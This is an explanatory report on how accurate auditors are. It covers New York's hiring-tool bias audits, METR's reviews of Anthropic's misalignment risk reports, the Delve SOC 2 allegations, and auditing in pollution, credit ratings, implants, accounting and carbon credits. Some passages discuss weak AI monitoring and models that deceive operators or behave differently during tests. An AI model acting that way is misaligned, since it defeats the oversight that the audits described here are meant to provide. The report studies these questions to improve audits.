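In an invented example, 1,000 systems apply for a certificate and 200 of them are bad. The auditor has a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 10%, so it certifies 20 bad systems and 720 good ones. About 2.7% of the certified systems are bad. In general, the share is

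*bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*))

where *b* is the base rate, *f* is the false-pass rate and *g* is the false-fail rate. The table gives the result for other invented values of *b* and *f*, keeping *g* at 10%.

| Bad systems among applicants | Bad systems among those a careful auditor certifies (*f* = 10%) | Bad systems among those a careless auditor certifies (*f* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
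| 20% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |

The systems a careful auditor certifies can fail more often than those a careless auditor certifies (10% against 2.8%) if the careful auditor has weaker applicants. An insurer or regulator that ranked auditors by this failure rate could therefore penalise the better one, unless it adjusted for the kind of applicants each auditor had.

### New York City's bias audits

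New York City was one of the first places to require AI audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues" within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. An auditor doesn't need accreditation, registration or experience.

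The required audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, and the audit has no false-pass rate to measure. Two auditors could report different ratios for the same tool because the rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data and, in some circumstances, use other employers' data or test data.

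*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, is the best-known study of New York City's Local Law 144. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". The study measured whether employers published audits, not whether the audits were accurate.

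Another 2024 study, *Auditing Work* by Lara Groves and colleagues, drew on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. People in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the city's definition did little to settle the disagreement.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools.

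Two reviewers checked the same companies under an AI law, and one found one possible violation while the other found 17. Published comparisons of this kind are rare. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful. But the reviewers were mostly checking whether employers had published what the law requires, which should be much easier to agree on than whether an AI system is safe.

### What academic studies of AI audits contain

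Academic research also offers little evidence on how often auditors are right. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed work on audits that extend beyond an AI model to how it operates with other software, people and organisations. They screened 4,259 documents, mostly from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58. More than half of the 58 did not explicitly specify an auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach to auditing, in which the audited organisation largely checks itself.

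These figures are a poor guide to the commercial market. Almost two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, the searches predate ISO/IEC 42006, and the review covers only one type of AI audit. The review is better evidence that researchers have not agreed on what an auditor is than that working auditors ignore standards.

The review also helps explain why nobody can give a typical error rate. Only about a third of the documents used pass/fail or similar verdicts, and false passes cannot be counted without them. The audits assessed 33 different qualities in total, averaging seven per audit, so two auditors could disagree simply because they measured different things.

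An audit can also measure less than its readers think. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI for detecting melanoma that was presented as an assessment of whole systems but measured only the models' performance. A hospital that relied on such an audit might never learn of a fault in how its own software sends images to the model. The audit's numbers could all be correct, and repeating it would produce the same result without revealing the fault.

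### How withheld evidence changed METR's view of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm, and METR has reviewed parts of several of them. One section of the August 2026 report covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on Anthropic's internal version, which contained material left out of the public version.

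Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

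A simple count of verdicts would record this as agreement between a company and its outside reviewer and miss the most useful part of the review. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion could become outdated with the next model, whereas a conclusion based on effective safeguards might last longer. A reviewer who saw only the public version could have reached the same verdict while being too optimistic about the monitoring.

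This is one case, not a controlled experiment. A proper test would compare METR's team with an equally skilled one that saw only the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's account, so even the internal version may have left out something important. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. If companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than those they block.

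METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw the private report and extensive other data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Disagreeing about whether a threshold has been crossed is closer to disputing a pass than disagreeing about why risk is low, especially if crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger extra precautions.

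METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR had little financial reason to cover for the companies.

A review can also lead a company to change the material being reviewed, which makes errors harder to count. METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, one of the original text and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. If a company fixes a problem before the final verdict, the record may show only a pass and not that the auditor caught the problem.

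The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review might catch gaps in the argument with little effort. But Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the Claude models are safe, because of the risk of shared blind spots.

### The Delve allegations

The most detailed recent allegations of false audit reports concern security reports such as SOC 2, not AI audits. A SOC 2 report covers a company's security controls. US business customers often request one from software suppliers, and only licensed accounting firms may issue it. In March 2026, an anonymous customer of the compliance-software firm Delve alleged that the firm had supplied fabricated evidence and pre-written audit conclusions to hundreds of clients (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The case matters for AI because companies often find their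 AI auditors through compliance-software firms too.

The allegations rest largely on draft reports that leaked in December 2025. According to deepdelver:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices.
- All 259 reports that covered a period of several months had identical tests and conclusions, down to the same missing word.
- All 259 also stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left.
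- Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls themselves and issue the final reports, and that the reports share wording because clients adopt the same standard controls. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he announced free re-audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network and a halt to any automation involved in auditors' work. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and mixed it with fabricated claims.

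Standard controls could explain the reports' similar descriptions of security measures, but not their identical findings about what happened at each company. Some of the leaked files were test documents, but even if only 200 of the 259 concerned real companies, and each had a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of them did would be less than 1 in 25,000.

Delve's better defence is that these were drafts, which the auditors could still correct. deepdelver replies that a comparison with several published final reports found no changes to the text. One client had replaced the standard description of its security with a detailed one of its own, but its report kept the same tests and conclusions. Kaushik's account of a cyberattack, if true, explains how the files got out, but not why they were so similar. The allegations remain disputed, and the anonymous author's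 claims about what individuals knew are much harder to check than the text of the reports.

#### What the professional bodies did

The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, tightened its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the risk of accounting firms relying on software platforms and producing identical reports. This is very similar to the Delve case, which the article doesn't mention. In May, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines, they may now select several files, often about five, and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests can lead them to classify the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may then have to get outsiders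 to review its completed audits.

Five files should be enough to expose a firm that copies most of its work. If half of a firm's reports were copies of one template, a random five would include at least two of them 81% of the time. If only a tenth were copies, the figure would be about 8%. A firm that copied reports for a small share of its clients could therefore easily pass this test.

Delve's clients also bought certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Accreditation bodies could have acted against any accredited firm that issued these certificates improperly. No accreditation body appears to have commented publicly on the case, although they may have investigated privately.

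Inc. reports that several Delve clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were switching to rival platforms. If the allegations against Delve are broadly right, hundreds of worthless reports passed through a system that already had licensed auditors, written standards and peer review, and a leak exposed them. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, says that such practices are probably not the norm but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

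### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare the error rates of accredited and unaccredited AI auditors, and none appears to report an experiment in which several auditors independently carried out a full audit of the same AI system. This is partly because accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is so new. Audit files are also usually confidential, and neither an auditor nor its client has much reason to pay for a second audit that might embarrass them both.

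Tests of AI models give some idea of how much two competent auditors might differ. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's warning that safety evaluations can be difficult to reproduce. Results can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. They can also depend on reviewers' judgement, as when METR's reviewers roughly halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities. Before blaming an auditor for a surprising result, a researcher would need to know how much results vary when the same auditor repeats the work.

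A good study would give accredited and unaccredited auditors the same AI systems, some with planted faults. If the true rate of passing faulty systems were 10% for accredited auditors and 30% for unaccredited ones, each group would need to audit roughly 60 faulty systems for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The study would also need some systems without faults, because otherwise an auditor that failed every system would look perfect.

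The auditors would have to come from many firms, because with only two or three in each group, one unusually good firm could decide the result. Even if the accredited group did clearly better, the reason might be only that good firms are more likely to seek accreditation, not that accreditation improves their work. Testing the same firms before and after they became accredited would help separate these explanations, though some firms would improve with practice anyway.

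Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, and to make the results public. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thoroughly an auditor had investigated and how much it had relied on the company's claims. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. The levels would make audits easier to compare, but they grade the auditor's access and methods rather than the accuracy of its conclusions. Repeat assessments like those the FRONTIER Act would allow could start to provide evidence of accuracy if the government published how often the second team disagreed with the first.

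## Evidence from auditors and certifiers in other markets

AI auditing still lacks evidence on rules about who may audit, but older markets provide some. As in AI auditing, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor in most of these markets. The markets differ from AI auditing, and from each other, in how easily someone else can find out that an auditor was wrong.

| Market | Rules it bears on | How auditors' mistakes came to light |
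|---|---|---|
| Industrial pollution in Gujarat, India | Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor | A second team measured the same pollutants days later |
| Working conditions in suppliers' factories | Experience, training, rotation and payment | Researchers compared different audits of the same factory |
| Credit ratings | Official recognition | Borrowers defaulted |
| Breast implants | Official designation | Implants ruptured, and inspectors found the wrong silicone |
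| US company accounts | Inspection after entry | Inspectors read the auditors' files |
| Carbon credits | Private approval with little public oversight | Researchers re-estimated what the projects had achieved |

### Assignment and payment: the Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The formal entry rules for private auditors were strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees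 to carry out. Many auditors were apparently no longer taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
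2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on their accuracy.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took repeat measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and auditors had passed roughly two-thirds of these violations. Under the new system they passed about one in seven. (These false-pass rates assume that auditors rarely reported a legal reading as illegal.)

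Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other group six months after the last audits. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. Gujarat's qualification rules therefore seem to have admitted people who could measure pollution, but the rules didn't make them report what they found.

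The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the evidence is weaker because the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system.

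A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a related experiment in which government inspectors visited some plants more than twice as often as others. The inspectors cited the more frequently visited plants for more violations, but those plants didn't cut their pollution significantly. The report also estimates that the new audit system would cost about $580 more per plant each year, including $180 for the repeat measurements.

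Gujarat's regulator began assigning environmental auditors at random, setting their fees in advance and rechecking their work in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, as TaxTMI reports. Auditors qualify through experience or a national exam, and their registration lasts five years, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

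Gujarat provides the best evidence for California's idea of having officials assign AI auditors. It also weakens Scholl's objection that random assignment would destroy competition, because auditors there could earn more by being accurate even though no client chose them.

But the experiment depended on readings that a second team could repeat within days. A second AI auditor could similarly check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or give a stored copy of a model the same set of dangerous requests. Repeating a measurement can't settle whether a model would deceive its operators in a situation that nobody has tested. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the new system needed, while frontier AI has far fewer qualified auditors.

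### Experience and training: audits of suppliers' factories

Big brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory by different teams, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

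| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Longest-serving auditor has five years at the company instead of one | About 20% more |
| Longest-serving auditor has nine years instead of five | About 6% more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken one more in-house course | About 2% more |
| An auditor has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team has trained in the rules of a certification scheme | No clear difference |
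| An auditor has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team is all female or mixed, not all male | 6% to 7% more |

The two figures for experience are calculated from the study's rounded coefficients, which imply that the benefit peaks at around nine years. A rule requiring two or three years would therefore capture much of the gain, while a ten-year minimum would exclude many good auditors for little benefit. The study couldn't show whether one veteran per team is enough, because a team's average experience predicted violations about as well as the experience of its longest-serving member.

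These results are less certain than those from Gujarat because nobody repeated the audits to check how many violations there were. A team that records more violations may be more observant or just fussier. But the company mostly assigned auditors by language and availability, so it probably didn't send its best teams to the worst factories.

Who paid the auditor made much less difference here than the whole package of reforms did in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually couldn't choose a lenient auditor. That fits the view that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, though the two studies measured different things.

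For AI, the study's result on training is probably more useful than its result on years of service. Factory auditors used much the same checklist throughout the period, whereas an AI auditor's early experience may concern systems that no longer exist. The in-house courses taught practical skills such as spotting falsified payrolls, and AI auditors could similarly learn to spot edited logs or a model that behaves differently during tests. The study found no clear benefit from training in certification schemes, which is a reason not to rely heavily on short courses in ISO/IEC 42001, although it didn't test courses of that kind. The small effect of repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors, but in AI a returning auditor's knowledge of a complicated system might outweigh that effect.

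### Official recognition: credit-rating agencies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognising certain credit-rating agencies in 1975, based mainly on whether investors already relied on their ratings. Regulators then let banks hold less capital against highly rated investments. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

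Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help explain such errors. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

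Neither study tested the effect of official recognition, since no comparable group of unrecognised agencies was rating the same mortgages. But recognition didn't prevent the failure, and it may have made the failure worse by giving high ratings legal value whether or not they were accurate. Scholl argues that if an agency's employee doubted a top rating, the bank would take the investment to a more compliant competitor. In 2008, the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. This made it harder for banks to pay only for ratings they liked, but banks still chose the agency.

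The comparison with AI would be closest if a law required a favourable audit report before a model could be released. California's SB 813 gives audits much less weight than that.

The agencies also all assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once. Assigning agencies at random wouldn't have corrected that error. AI evaluators who rely on the same tests could also make the same mistakes.

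### Official designation: the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone that it wasn't allowed to use. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified that the implants met EU rules. It has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

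Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed PIP's fraud. A French court found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In February 2021, a French appeal court ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made. Three months later, the Paris appeal court cleared TÜV of liability towards many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) says that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions and found that a notified body couldn't have detected the fraud.

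The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act on signs that a product broke the rules. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) explains that the ruling was more about the role of notified bodies than about whether TÜV, the notified body in the case, was liable. The EU has since tightened its rules, and notified bodies for higher-risk devices must now make a surprise visit at least every five years.

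The PIP scandal shows what a quality-system certificate can miss, though one scandal can't show how often notified bodies fail, because the many devices they certified correctly never made the news. The lesson is directly relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, because a company could show an AI auditor an excellent procedure for approving models and then release one that never went through it. Comparing gel purchases with production was an inexpensive way to catch PIP, and AI auditors could check a developer's computing records against the training runs it disclosed.

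The February 2021 ruling was worth at least €39 million to the women, or €3,000 each, which gives certifiers a strong reason to make such comparisons. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed IVOs would remove that reason in the cases it covers.

### Supervision after entry: inspections of company auditors

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Firms that audit US public companies must register with it, and it can inspect and punish them. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 of these companies, and it inspects most others every three years. Its most serious category of finding, "Part I.A", mainly covers audits in which the firm didn't collect enough evidence to support its opinion, whether or not the client's accounts were correct.

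The table shows the share of inspected audits with these deficiencies. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| Year of inspection | Four largest firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | Not given |
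| 2021 | 16% | Not given |
| 2022 | 26% | Not given |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | Not given |

The next two largest firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). All these firms had passed the same entry test, so a client can learn little about the quality of an audit from a firm's registration.

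These rates don't show how common poor audits are overall, because the PCAOB concentrates on audits and topics it considers risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that the results may not represent a firm's other work or be comparable between firms or years. The centre represents auditors, but the point is correct. The samples are also small. At PwC, six of the 64 audits inspected in 2025 had serious deficiencies. Even if the 64 had been a random sample, the firm's true rate could plausibly have been from 4% to 19%.

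The sharp fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that the change from 2024 was due to chance. Either better audits or gentler inspections might explain it. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes the board and its inspection programme as mostly reconstituted, and Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the budget and about 5% to staff.

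Better evidence that supervision works comes from studies with a comparison group. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox 2011) finds that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law, and that they had tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Other differences between countries, or other parts of the law, could explain some of this, but both results suggest that compulsory registration combined with inspection can improve a market, partly by driving out weak firms.

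This kind of supervision suits AI better than Gujarat's repeat measurements do, because an inspector can judge whether an auditor collected enough evidence without knowing whether the AI system is safe. The main obstacle is that AI auditors lack the detailed standards accountants have for what counts as enough. AI auditors also do far fewer audits, so inspectors would have small samples. If an inspector checked ten of a firm's audits at random and found nothing wrong, the firm's true deficiency rate could still be as high as about 26%. Inspectors of AI auditors should choose at least some files at random every year and publish those results separately, so that outsiders could tell a real improvement from a change in which audits were inspected.

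### Weak public oversight: carbon credits

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project has removed or kept out of the atmosphere. Companies buy credits voluntarily to offset their emissions. Private registries write the rules and approve the auditors, and each project's developer chooses and pays an approved auditor. Verra, the largest registry, also generally requires its auditors to hold accreditation from an outside body.

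Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. In a longer study, they examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to significantly overstate their benefits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects.

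That figure is not an error rate. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers chose the 95 projects because others had already flagged them. An auditor that wrongly approved only 3% of projects would have a 64% chance of at least one bad approval after 34 audits. The study does show that the bad approvals didn't come from a few rogue firms, so removing the worst auditors looks inadequate. It doesn't show whether accreditation helped, because it had no unaccredited auditors for comparison.

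Giles and Coglianese blame auditors' failures on financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). They also see a deeper problem, which is that no measurement at the time of the audit can rule out that the project would have gone ahead without the money from selling credits, or that a protected forest will burn down later. Either would make the credit worthless, so auditors have to judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible. A critic quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* replies that buyers now depend less on an auditor's yes or no, because rating firms grade projects on a scale of risk. These grades give buyers more information, but the rating firms face the same uncertainty about what would have happened without the project.

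Carbon credits are the most similar of these markets to frontier AI safety, because auditors in both have to judge a developer's argument about events that haven't happened. The Gujarat reforms might make such auditors less biased, but the auditors would still have no measurement that could settle whether the argument is correct.

AI audits are also harder to check afterwards because AI systems change so fast. Researchers could go back to carbon projects years later and compare protected forests with similar unprotected ones. An AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then, and nobody could check the original audit unless the developer had kept the model, its settings and its logs.
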